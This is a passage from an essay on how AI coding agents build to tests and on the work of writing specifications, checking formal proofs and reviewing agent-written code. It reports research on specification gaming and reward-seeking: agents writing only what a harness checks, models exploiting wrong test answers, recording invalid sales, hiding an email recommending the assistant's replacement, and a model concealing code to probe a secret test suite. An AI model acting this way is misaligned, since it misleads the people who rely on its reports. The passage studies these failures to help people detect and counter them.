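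Sumner and Anthropic could reply that the missing check should simply be added to the harness. The audit is already a script, and an agent that saw "the demo does not use the library's resizing code" would probably fix it. I expect this to work for the library but not to fix the next unscored thing, such as the publishing file. It also matters which check they add. The script credits the library for any real call from the demo, so an agent could add a token call and keep its second copy. The ablation is harder to satisfy that way, because it tests whether anything breaks when the library stops working.

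Bun's tests run the product itself, so an agent working on Bun had no separate demo where it could put the behaviour. The risk that Ma and colleagues describe is greatest when the tests run something other than the product, as they must for a library.

### Three failures that people run together

A faulty check gives its best score to something the person doesn't want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described the classic case in 2016, a boat that scored more by circling than it would have by racing properly. The database that stored no data is another example, because a real database would have scored lower on speed.

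Agents can build to the test even without such a fault. A correct Angular library would have scored 222, so the agents would have lost no points by writing one, but a page that behaved like the library could pass the same tests. The stubbed functions in the Bun port were a similar case, since a complete port would have compiled too.

The libraries written without tests were merely incomplete. Their owner could run the tests, see 165 out of 222 and ask for the rest.

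Each problem needs a different fix. The owner of a faulty check has to correct it, and making it stricter in other respects won't help. A narrow but accurate check can stay if a second check covers what it misses. When the work is incomplete, the agent only needs to do more of it. Giving the agent the tests is a good way to achieve this, though it may cause the second problem.

Researchers disagree about whether building to the test is a kind of specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' two-part definition includes it, because the user didn't intend it and it scored highly. Ma and colleagues treat it as separate because the tests were valid. They are also unsure whether to blame the agents' integrity or their competence. An agent that writes only what the test harness can check seems to know what it is leaving out, but if it then reports that the library is complete, it may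 not have noticed the omissions.

### How often models exploit a faulty check

The eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built are mostly about faulty checks. In two of them, the model gets a programming problem in which the expected answer for one of the tests is wrong, so only an incorrect program can pass every test. The model has three attempts, and after each it sees the expected outputs and its program's own.

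Other settings don't involve code. A customer service agent can improve its ratings by sending the feedback link to friendly customers and pretending to forget it with angry ones. A sales agent, on the last day of the quarter, can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. An email assistant can hide a message in which a colleague recommends replacing the assistant. The measure in the email setting is how much more often the model hides this message than a similar one about replacing a different product, so that ordinary carelessness doesn't count as gaming.

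Grok 4 exploited the checks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. Rates of exploitation were highest on the easy programming problems, in the sales job, and on multiple-choice questions where the prompt revealed that a wrong answer would score well.

Reinforcement learning had the clearest influence on gaming. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open models before and after their developers trained them this way. All four gamed more afterwards, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Averaged over the settings, the increase was 301% for programming and 43% for everything else, which makes sense if the developers trained mostly on mathematics and code.

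Some of that increase probably comes from greater ability, because a few of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to cheat. Olmo 3 had the smallest increase, and its starting version had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning.

Letting a model reason for longer slightly raised the rate of gaming. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

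Two changes to the prompt reduced gaming, though neither ended it. The first gave the model an acceptable alternative, such as permission to skip a task it couldn't do. In the data-entry setting with the empty file, this brought the gaming rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. It worked less well on the programming problems. The second change forbade the specific trick, which nearly eliminated invalid sales but also had less effect on programming. In a real project, nobody would have a complete list of tricks to forbid. An instruction to leave a comment instead of guessing, like the one in Bun's rulebook, is closer to the first change, and a person can write it without knowing what will go wrong.

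The programming settings are ambiguous, however. A model that sees what output a test expects may conclude that the test's author wants that output, even if it looks odd. This would have been correct in the Angular experiment, where the agents had instructions to copy the original's bugs. A rate from these settings therefore shows how often a model follows a test when it conflicts with the written description, which isn't always the wrong choice.

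These models date from 2025, but newer ones still do this. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026 and found the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about a secret test suite. It had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model with that harness.

### Training as a cause

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do the task or to please the grader. Behaviour alone usually can't show which, because both aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards good work. So they changed what the model believed about the grader and watched whether its behaviour changed.

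They had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. One style was double quotation marks instead of single ones, which makes no difference to what a program does. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

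gap = R(grader wants double, users want single) − R(grader wants single, users want double)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The documents have to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because a helpful model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too, as models did in early trials. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

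They applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later snapshots tended to side more with the grader, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the snapshots' preference changed much less over the run.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. An early snapshot broke it 40% of the time if the documents had said that the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 24% of the time if they had said that it rewards honesty. For a late snapshot the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The o3 that OpenAI released had further training, so these figures don't describe the product, but they do suggest what this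 kind of reinforcement learning does when nothing counteracts it.

In a separate experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 33 points on average, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

Why would such a habit spread? Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

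change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w + transmission

Here z measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, and w is the attempt's reward. The first term, selection, depends only on whether the trait and the reward are correlated. The second term covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 attempts at programming tasks and thinks about what the grader will check in ten of them. Eight of those ten pass, as do 45 of the other 90. The covariance between thinking about the grader and passing is 0.08 − 0.53 × 0.10 = 0.027. Dividing that by the average reward of 0.53 gives an increase of about 0.05, so if the next round of attempts resembles the successful ones, the share that involve thinking about the grader rises from 10% to 15%. At the same pass rates, it exceeds half after five rounds. Thinking about the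 grader spreads because it is correlated with passing, even if no one rewards it directly.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. It tracked features of the model's internal activity and found that whether a feature rose or fell matched the sign of its correlation with reward at the start of training.

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that varied training can favor the habit of working out what the grader wants, because that habit may help in every kind of task, while a trick that works in only one kind can't spread beyond it. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, this habit can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. If that holds for real AI models, developers can't get rid of the habit just by adding more kinds of tasks.

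The evidence from other models is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, however, found a 32% rise in gaming for Olmo 3. If both results are right, a model can learn to exploit checks more often without becoming more oriented toward the grader.

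*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes exploiting a reward from reasoning about how one will be graded. The circling boat exploited its reward without any concept of reward. Conversely, a model may see that it could store the expected answers in its program, decide that a grader would probably catch this, and write an honest solution. Its owner gets good code for as long as the model expects someone to check it.

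Ma and colleagues mention training on test results as one possible cause of the Angular result, but their experiment can't distinguish it from other causes. The note about what the harness can observe does sound as if the model had its grader in mind, which fits this view.

### A maintainer's account

A person who delegates work can't change how the model learned, but they can decide which checks the agent can influence. Apache SkyWalking's *Agentic Vibe Coding in a Mature OSS Project* describes how one of the project's maintainers had to learn this while replacing the engine that runs expressions in SkyWalking's own small languages. SkyWalking is a nine-year-old program for monitoring other software, and hundreds of organisations' dashboards and alerts depended on the engine, so the new one had to behave exactly like the old one. With AI agents, the maintainer changed about 77,000 lines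 in five weeks and estimates that the same work would take a senior engineer five to eight months.

At first the maintainer hoped that clearly stating the inputs and expected outputs would be enough. But Claude sometimes "change[d] code in unreasonable ways just to make the spec tests pass". The outputs were right, but the code solved the particular test case and ignored how the rest of the program worked. Claude was again building to the test, this time in a project where the tests ran the real product. Bun's advantage over the Angular library protects behaviour but does little for the design of the code.

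Some of the checks were also faulty because Claude misunderstood what the code should do and wrote tests whose expected values matched its mistake. The tests passed, which hid the error. The maintainer had OpenAI's Codex review the tests, and it caught several of the wrong values.

The maintainer had also planned from the start to run more than 1,290 expressions through both the old and the new engine and to require identical results, a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone catching the two problems. In a differential test like this, the old program supplies the expected value, so the agent can't choose it. The maintainer credits this test and the project's existing full-system tests with making it safe to work so fast, and tells others never to let an AI write code without tests. The account comes from one person and doesn't include how often either problem occurred.

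A new engine would have passed the comparison between the engines if it gave the right answers, even through code nobody could extend, so the maintainer also read how the solution worked. They watched Claude as it wrote and stopped it by hand whenever it hit a conflict with the plan and started to improvise around it, which happened regularly.

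## The view that most intent is lost in writing the specification

SkyWalking's maintainer could use an old engine to determine which answers were right. Someone who orders a new program starts with only an idea of what they want. They write it down in a document, and then they or an agent turn the document into checks. Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, thinks the main threat to reliable software lies in these two steps. He expects better specs to help more than better code generation, and he wants AI models to help people write specs that a computer can check.

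On this view, agents mostly build what people give them. Even the Angular experiment can be interpreted this way. The task file asked for a reusable library, but nobody turned that sentence into a check, so the request was lost between the document and the tests. Ma and colleagues put the loss in the agents' work, since the sentence was there for them to read. A project owner who agreed with them would watch the agents more closely, while one who held this view would look through the document for sentences that have no check.

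Lahiri argues that programmers can test code against a spec, but that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". If people also stop reading the code, a mistake in the spec can reach the finished program unnoticed. Better agents would not prevent this, because they would only follow the mistaken spec more exactly.

He is optimistic that models can do much of the writing. In one experiment he reports, models read descriptions of functions and wrote postconditions, which are rules that a function's output must satisfy. When tested on hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, these postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool for inferring such rules had missed. They are useful as an extra check, but a team that relied on them alone would have missed most of the bugs.

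### Judging a spec before any code exists

Nobody can calculate a spec's soundness (rejecting nothing the user would accept) or its completeness (rejecting everything else), because nobody can list every acceptable program. Lahiri's method estimates both from a few examples the user has confirmed. The spec is sound on those examples if it accepts all the confirmed outputs. To estimate completeness, a program corrupts the outputs and counts how many corrupted ones the spec rejects.

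The weak spec for finding the common elements of two lists required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none repeat. Suppose the user confirms that the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 should give 2, 3. The corrected spec in this table requires that an element be in the result *exactly when* it is in both lists, and keeps the rule about repeats.

| Output | Weak spec | Corrected spec |
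|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (confirmed) | accepts | accepts |
| 2, 3, 4 | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects | rejects |
| 2 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 2 | accepts | accepts |

Both specs are sound on this example. The weak one rejects two of the five altered outputs, for a completeness of 40%, and the corrected one rejects four, or 80%.

The last row shows a limit of the calculation. If the user only wants to know which elements the lists share, the output 3, 2 is correct and the corrected spec has no fault. If the user wants the elements in their original order, the spec still lacks a rule. The program that altered the output cannot determine which the user wants.

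Soundness is just as hard to establish from a few examples. A spec that also required ascending order would accept the answer 2, 3 and look sound. But if the user wanted the original order, it would wrongly reject 3, 1 as the answer for the lists 3, 1 and 1, 3.

Even so, the automatic estimate can be more accurate than human judgment. Across the full evaluation, it revealed three mislabelled specs and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

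### TiCoder's questions

If only the user can judge a spec, their time is the scarce resource. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped to develop, tries to use it well by asking about concrete cases:

1. The user writes a request, and a model writes several candidate programs and several candidate tests.
2. TiCoder looks for a test on which the candidate programs give different answers.
3. The user sees that test and answers "Yes", "No" or "Undef", for cases where the request leaves the result undefined.
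4. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer, ranks the rest and moves on to another test.

In Lahiri's example, the user asks for code that finds the shared elements of two lists. They approve a test in which 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 give 2, 3, then reject one in which 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 give 2, 2. The rejection means that the result should not contain repeats, so TiCoder removes every candidate that keeps them. The user has settled this point, which they might never have thought to write down, without reading any code.

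In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 40% of AI-written programs without TiCoder and 84% with it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder, and they could keep the tests they approved to catch later regressions. But the problems were short benchmark exercises, and the study measured how well people judged code, not whether a finished product did what they wanted.

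TiCoder finds an ambiguity only if the candidate programs handle it differently. In the billing example, the shop manager wants to hold back both copies of any customer number that occurs twice. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, as typical model-written code does, no test distinguishes them and the manager is never asked about duplicates. Generating more varied candidates would help, but Lahiri notes that this becomes expensive for large pieces of code and tasks that involve many functions.

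### When agents turn sentences into checks

On a large project, agents usually also write many of the checks. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how faithfully agents do this. They split the documentation for 30 features from 13 open-source Python projects into single requirements, each of which a program could break while satisfying the others. In each of the resulting 291 tasks, an agent received one requirement, the project's code and a working implementation, and had to write checks and a set of inputs to run them on.

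Zhong and colleagues then ran the checks on programs the agent had not seen. One program broke the requirement in a way that the project's own tests didn't catch. The others satisfied it but differed from the original in some way the requirement didn't cover. The researchers counted a set of checks as faithful only if it rejected the faulty program and accepted all the correct ones, including the original.

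One requirement comes from astropy, a library for astronomers. A function must raise a particular error if its input is "not None, a string, or a Cosmology instance". The broken version also accepted numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a check that required the error for every value outside the three permitted kinds and required nothing for permitted values, which matches the requirement exactly. If the check had also required the exact wording of the original error message, it would have rejected programs that the requirement allows.

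| Agent's model | Faithful | Missed the violation | Rejected a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 18% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50% | 35% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45% | 33% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 26% | 15% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100% because some checks had both faults. Lahiri calls checks incomplete if they miss bugs and unsound if they raise false alarms. Benchmarks that count only the bugs found would rank GPT-5.6 Sol well ahead of GLM-5.3, although the two were about equally faithful.

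If agents keep working until every check passes, a false alarm will cause one of them to change a correct program, and the product will end up with a requirement nobody intended.

The agents missed violations more often because their checks were weak than because they chose poor inputs, at least for three of the four models. Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' inputs with ones known to expose the violation. For Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, their checks still missed about three quarters of the violations they had missed before.

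For 100 of the tasks, they also repeated the experiment with the *broken* program as the working example. The agents were told to follow the written requirement, but not whether the example met it. Faithfulness fell by 19 to 31 percentage points, so the agents were evidently taking much of their idea of correct behaviour from the code in front of them. That habit does little harm in a port, because the old code is the spec. But when an agent writes tests for a feature it has just written, the code it is looking at may well be wrong, which is how Claude's tests for SkyWalking came to contain Claude's own mistakes.

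These figures probably overstate the failure rate for everyday bugs, because the experiment included only broken programs that passed the existing tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since. But the figures leave out any intent lost in first putting the wish into words, because the requirements came from finished documentation. The experiment supports Lahiri's claim that much intent is lost in writing the specification, but it doesn't show that most of it is, because nobody measured how often the same agents would have written correct code from the same requirements.

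### How an accident becomes a requirement

Fawcett (2026), in *Rebuild Dossier*, gives two examples of invented requirements that an agent then built. Fawcett's tool records how an existing web application behaves and turns the recording into a spec and tests. A separate agent then rebuilds the application from them.

One application had a number that counted up when the page opened. The tool recorded the page's text while the counter was still at 0 and took its screenshot partway through the count, at "104+". The new agent built a page that permanently displays "104+".

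In the other application, a test typed into a field before the page had finished loading its code, so the text disappeared. No real user types that early. The agent made the test pass by bypassing the framework's normal input handling. This made the application's code more awkward, and the requirement it satisfied came from the speed of the test script.

Fawcett says that no rate can be inferred from these two cases. They may share a cause, since both involve a value recorded at the wrong moment. He has withdrawn several other claims in the report, including the claim that the tool mechanically enforced all its rules, but he has not withdrawn his account of these cases.

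Both agents did what the documents and tests required, without gaming them, as Lahiri's view predicts. A person who had used the original application would have recognised both mistakes immediately, but the rebuilding agent had no way to tell a feature from a measurement artefact.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in one line

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. This check is almost beyond doubt, so if the kernel accepts the proof, a reader only has to ask whether the statement says what its author meant.

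In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. An earlier formal proof, of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, took about 20 person-years and about 500,000 lines, according to Hales.

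According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote one of those 13 million lines, the statement of the theorem, and left the mathematics and the rest of the code to the agents. A separate program confirmed that this line matches the statement of the theorem already in Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have checked. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. A sceptical reader can therefore inspect the line, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, and rely on the computer to check the rest.

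The other 29,510 theorems in the proof do not have to match anybody's intent. The agents wrote several false statements. On the last day, an agent acting as a reviewer approved one, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the statement. Missing the error would have wasted time, but it couldn't have made the final theorem wrong, because a false statement has no valid proof.

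All this relies on Lean working correctly. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug, now patched, that made Lean display a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked. Anthropic had two independent programs recheck its own proof of the theorem.

The one line conveys only the wish to know that the theorem is true. Mathematicians also want other things from a proof, such as code that others can build on, and Anthropic says that most of this proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. Software is much harder to specify. Nobody could state in one line what Bun should do, and much of what its users rely on appears only in the old code and the tests.

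### Formal statements that say something else

Even a one-line statement can be wrong. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The example is a Lean statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean accepts it as well-formed. But the statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

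That mistake would soon come to light, since nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement *easier* to prove is more dangerous. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved the result in Lean. In Nguyễn and Buzzard's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), an online discussion, Buzzard asked someone to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy". Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao explaining that Erdős himself had omitted a key hypothesis, without which the problem follows from a known result. Nobody had noticed the omission until Aristotle solved the problem as Erdős wrote it.

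The machine did exactly what the document said, but a leading mathematician had left something out of the document. Few examples support Lahiri's view better. The solution also showed people what was wrong with the question, so building the wrong thing can reveal a fault in a spec if someone looks at the result and is surprised by it.

Such faults are common in the collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five of these collections and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Many of these are warnings or repeats of the same problem in another variant, but a computer could confirm the fault in 398 of them. Some statements were false. Others had conditions that nothing can satisfy, and because anything follows from an impossible condition,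 a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the mathematics. Lean's conventions caused other faults. For instance, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

Longer statements are harder to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement is short but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them written by AI. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptions on the list. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would most likely have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

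People also assume that a formal proof covers more than it does. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, Buzzard says, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did. One paper settles a question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

Comparing the formal statement with the English one would catch many of the faults above, but it can also flag a correct addition. The instructions in *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates mathematical research into Lean, tell an agent to compare the two clause by clause and then in reverse, looking for anything in the Lean version that "the English does not ask for". *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the textbook sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum."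 Mathematicians take for granted that the set is not empty, so they leave that condition out. The faithful Lean version adds it because the theorem is false for an empty set, but an agent that followed the reverse comparison strictly would flag it.

So even in mathematics, a faithful translator has to know things the document doesn't say, and also what the person wants checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a polynomial with a faulty proof that gave two of the roots the wrong multiplicities. They asked the model to write that argument in Lean. It corrected the multiplicities and returned a valid proof. This would satisfy someone who wanted to know whether the statement is true, but someone who wanted their own argument checked would see Lean accept a proof and might wrongly conclude that their argument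 was right.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could correctly resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text. We can't infer from this worst-case result how often models misread ordinary texts.

### Guessing and asking

Some people who accept that specs are incomplete think a capable model could work out what the user left unsaid, or ask, instead of relying on the user to write a better spec.

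OpenAI has moved towards the first of these with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which revised its public description of how its models should behave. Models should now serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. They should treat instructions as *ordinarily* the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. In the shop, a model would notice that the integers are customer numbers and consider whether a duplicate is a mistake that somebody has to correct.

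The Model Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, but *What Prompts Don't Say* found that models don't always infer well. The experiment with broken examples in *SpecGuardBench* shows in more detail how they guess. Some agents wrote checks that rejected the example program, so either the checks or the program had to be wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that each model nearly always made the same choice between the two. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 treated their own checks as wrong, and the share of violations they detected fell from 66% to 33% and from 75% to 44%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro treated the program as wrong and still detected about as many violations as before, but their checks now rejected the correct original program in 29% and 41% of tasks, respectively. The agents had nobody to ask, whereas in a real project a person who knew the product could often have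 settled the matter with one answer.

An agent may also fail to see that an instruction has a second reading. Fawcett meant one instruction about the order of work to stop agents from building ahead of the tests. GPT-6 Astra took it to forbid any progress while a test was failing anywhere in the application, so it built one part and stopped. None of the other models tested had this problem. In a later randomised test, the model stalled in all five runs with the original sentence, all five with a paraphrase, and none of the five with a clarified version. A stall is easy to notice, but an equally odd reading that let the model continue could have led to a much worse result.

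The tools that ask questions use a rule to decide when to ask, rather than relying on the model to judge whether it is unsure. TiCoder asks where candidate programs disagree. Fawcett's rule is stricter. It lets the tool settle an ambiguity without asking only if its sources agree and there is some sign that a person made a decision, such as a comment in the code. If the sources merely agree, the tool asks, because they may all contain the same bug. This rule could catch the shop's duplicate problem, which TiCoder might miss, but it could also produce a great many questions. The two applications Fawcett tested contained no such comments, and he has yet to try the rule on real sources that conflict.

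Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how far a wrong guess would spread. Let p be the chance that the guess is wrong, k the number of files that would repeat it, r the time to repair one file and c the time the person needs to answer. Asking saves time if

p × k × r > c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's guess is wrong 5% of the time, repairing each affected file takes 20 minutes, and getting an answer takes five. If a choice affects one file, guessing adds an average of one minute of repairs, so the agent should guess. If 300 files will follow a rule, guessing adds an average of 300 minutes, and the agent should ask even if it is 99% sure. This assumes that somebody eventually notices the mistake and repairs it. The agent has even more reason to ask when a mistake would reach customers unnoticed, such as a second account disappearing from the billing program.

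## The view that people must still read the work, and whether AI reviewers can replace them

An agent can ask about a choice only if it notices there is one to make. If neither the agent nor whoever wrote the spec has thought of something, the last chance to catch it is when a person looks at the finished work. A person found the database that stored no data this way.

Reading code also teaches people how their own program works. Osmani (2026) recalls in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer used to read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept pace without anyone planning it. Teams learned how their systems fitted together by reading one another's changes. Now an agent can write a thousand lines in less time than Osmani needs to read a paragraph.

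A team that stops reading the work may find the next spec harder to write. Suppose the shop's programmer has never looked at the billing code, and the manager now wants to offer refunds. The programmer doesn't know that the program holds back customers whose numbers occur twice, so the refund spec won't mention them and the agents will have to guess how to handle them.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, use the term "comprehension debt" for understanding that a team fails to build now and will need later. They built a theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, mostly by working programmers, and offer it as a set of hypotheses for others to test. In this theory, agents produce more code, so reviewers read each change less closely, understand the program less and review the next change less well. AI-written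 code also looks polished, which makes reviewers less careful. Since no person had reasons for writing the code that way, reviewers have nobody to ask and must work out its purpose before judging whether it is correct. Some programmers respond by checking only the overall design, but then they lose track of the details even if they pay close attention.

Sumner has a good answer for Bun. The agents copied the structure of the Zig code so closely that anyone who understood the old program can find their way around the new one. What the team knew at the merge therefore still applies, but it doesn't help with code that agents have added since, or with a product that never had a human-written version.

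Reading code doesn't guarantee that it's good, either. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen quotes Kelley describing Bun's original code as "Hacks on top of hacks". Kelley says these problems began well before Sumner had access to language models.

### How long the Bun port would take to read

The merge added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in the 11 days, Sumner would have had to read more than one line a second around the clock.

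People who want to understand code read far more slowly than that. Assume 400 lines an hour, and a 40-hour week with nothing in it but reading:

1,009,272 ÷ 400 ÷ 40 ≈ 63 reviewer-weeks

Reading the port would take 126 weeks at 200 lines an hour, or 25 weeks at 1,000. Comparing every file with its Zig original, as Sumner did for the parts he read, would take longer. At the port's peak, when Claude was writing 1,300 lines a minute, keeping up would have taken 195 people reading 400 lines an hour each.

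Few developers would want to review the whole Bun port. In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) cites his own earlier finding that developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. At that rate, one developer would take about 17 years to review the port.

But 63 weeks of reading is less than half of the three engineer-years that Sumner thinks a port by hand would have taken. Five full-time readers could have read the whole port in about 13 weeks. Bun 1.4, planned as the first stable release in Rust, was still not out on August 17, more than 13 weeks after the merge. So they could have read every line before the stable release, at a price many companies would pay for a program this widely used.

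But the code kept changing. Piirainen reports that in one month an automated account called robobun made 15,800 commits to Bun, while Sumner made 790. By the time the five readers reached the last file, agents would have rewritten many of the earlier ones.

### What happens to the extra code

In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) withdraws his earlier claim that most teams respond to the large volume of AI code by approving it without proper review. He changed his mind the day after publishing that claim in an essay, when he read a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They followed about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms from 2021 to August 2026, using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for monitoring engineering teams.

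Woodruff reports that firms that adopted coding agents produced 44% more lines of code and 36% more pull requests. Pull requests took 56% longer to approve, partly because they waited longer for a reviewer. Reviewers also spent longer on each change and wrote 39% more comments. The firms shifted people's time from coding to review, where labor rose by 43%. They finished only about 14% more tasks, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

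Woodruff concludes that review works as a safeguard but is under heavy load. He cautions that firms that pay to monitor their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that a count of bug reports can miss serious failures. Bug reports are also a weak measure of how much intent survives, because a user who has never seen the spec may not know that a feature is missing.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. After three generations of AI tools, the latest being autonomous agents, developers made 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, which fits the idea that people are the bottleneck.

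Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly. In Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer already knew the code in 83% of reviews. Review capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of a program, and that number falls if people stop reading the code. Yet the pressure to read less will grow. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise by 58% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding has. Woodruff points out that a manager who looks only at approval times can't tell whether reviewers have got better at reading or have stopped.

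Researchers can study open-source projects more closely because their pull requests are public. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to fairly popular GitHub projects. Maintainers merged 71% of them, including 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. The researchers then examined 600 of the unmerged pull requests to find out why they weren't merged.

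| Why the pull request failed | Number, of 600 |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human attention | 228 |
| Another pull request already did the same thing | 142 |
| Failed the project's automatic build or tests | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| A feature the project didn't want | 24 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

Reviewers turned down only 58 of the 600 because the code was wrong, incomplete or unwanted. But nobody looked properly at the largest group, which had 228, so nobody knows how many of those did what the maintainers wanted.

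A merge doesn't prove that anyone read the code. In GitHub data that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to nearly the level for human-written ones, about 14%. The fall may not mean that people became more careful, because another study they cite found that individual reviewers comment less and approve more as they get used to agents. For 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if those checks count as independent, and less if they don't.

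Bun had more than 5,000 open pull requests in August 2026, compared with 441 for React. Sumner wrote that most of Bun's now "come from Claude prompting Claude". Piirainen, a disappointed Bun user, sees the queue as a sign of trouble. Many of the 5,000 may be duplicates that nobody needs to read closely, but finding out which ones matter also takes time. Alam, Mondal and Roy spent about 100 hours working out why 326 bug fixes by agents had failed, or 18 minutes each (*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, 2026). At that pace, one person would need about 38 weeks just to sort through Bun's queue.

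### What OpenAI's engineers stopped reading

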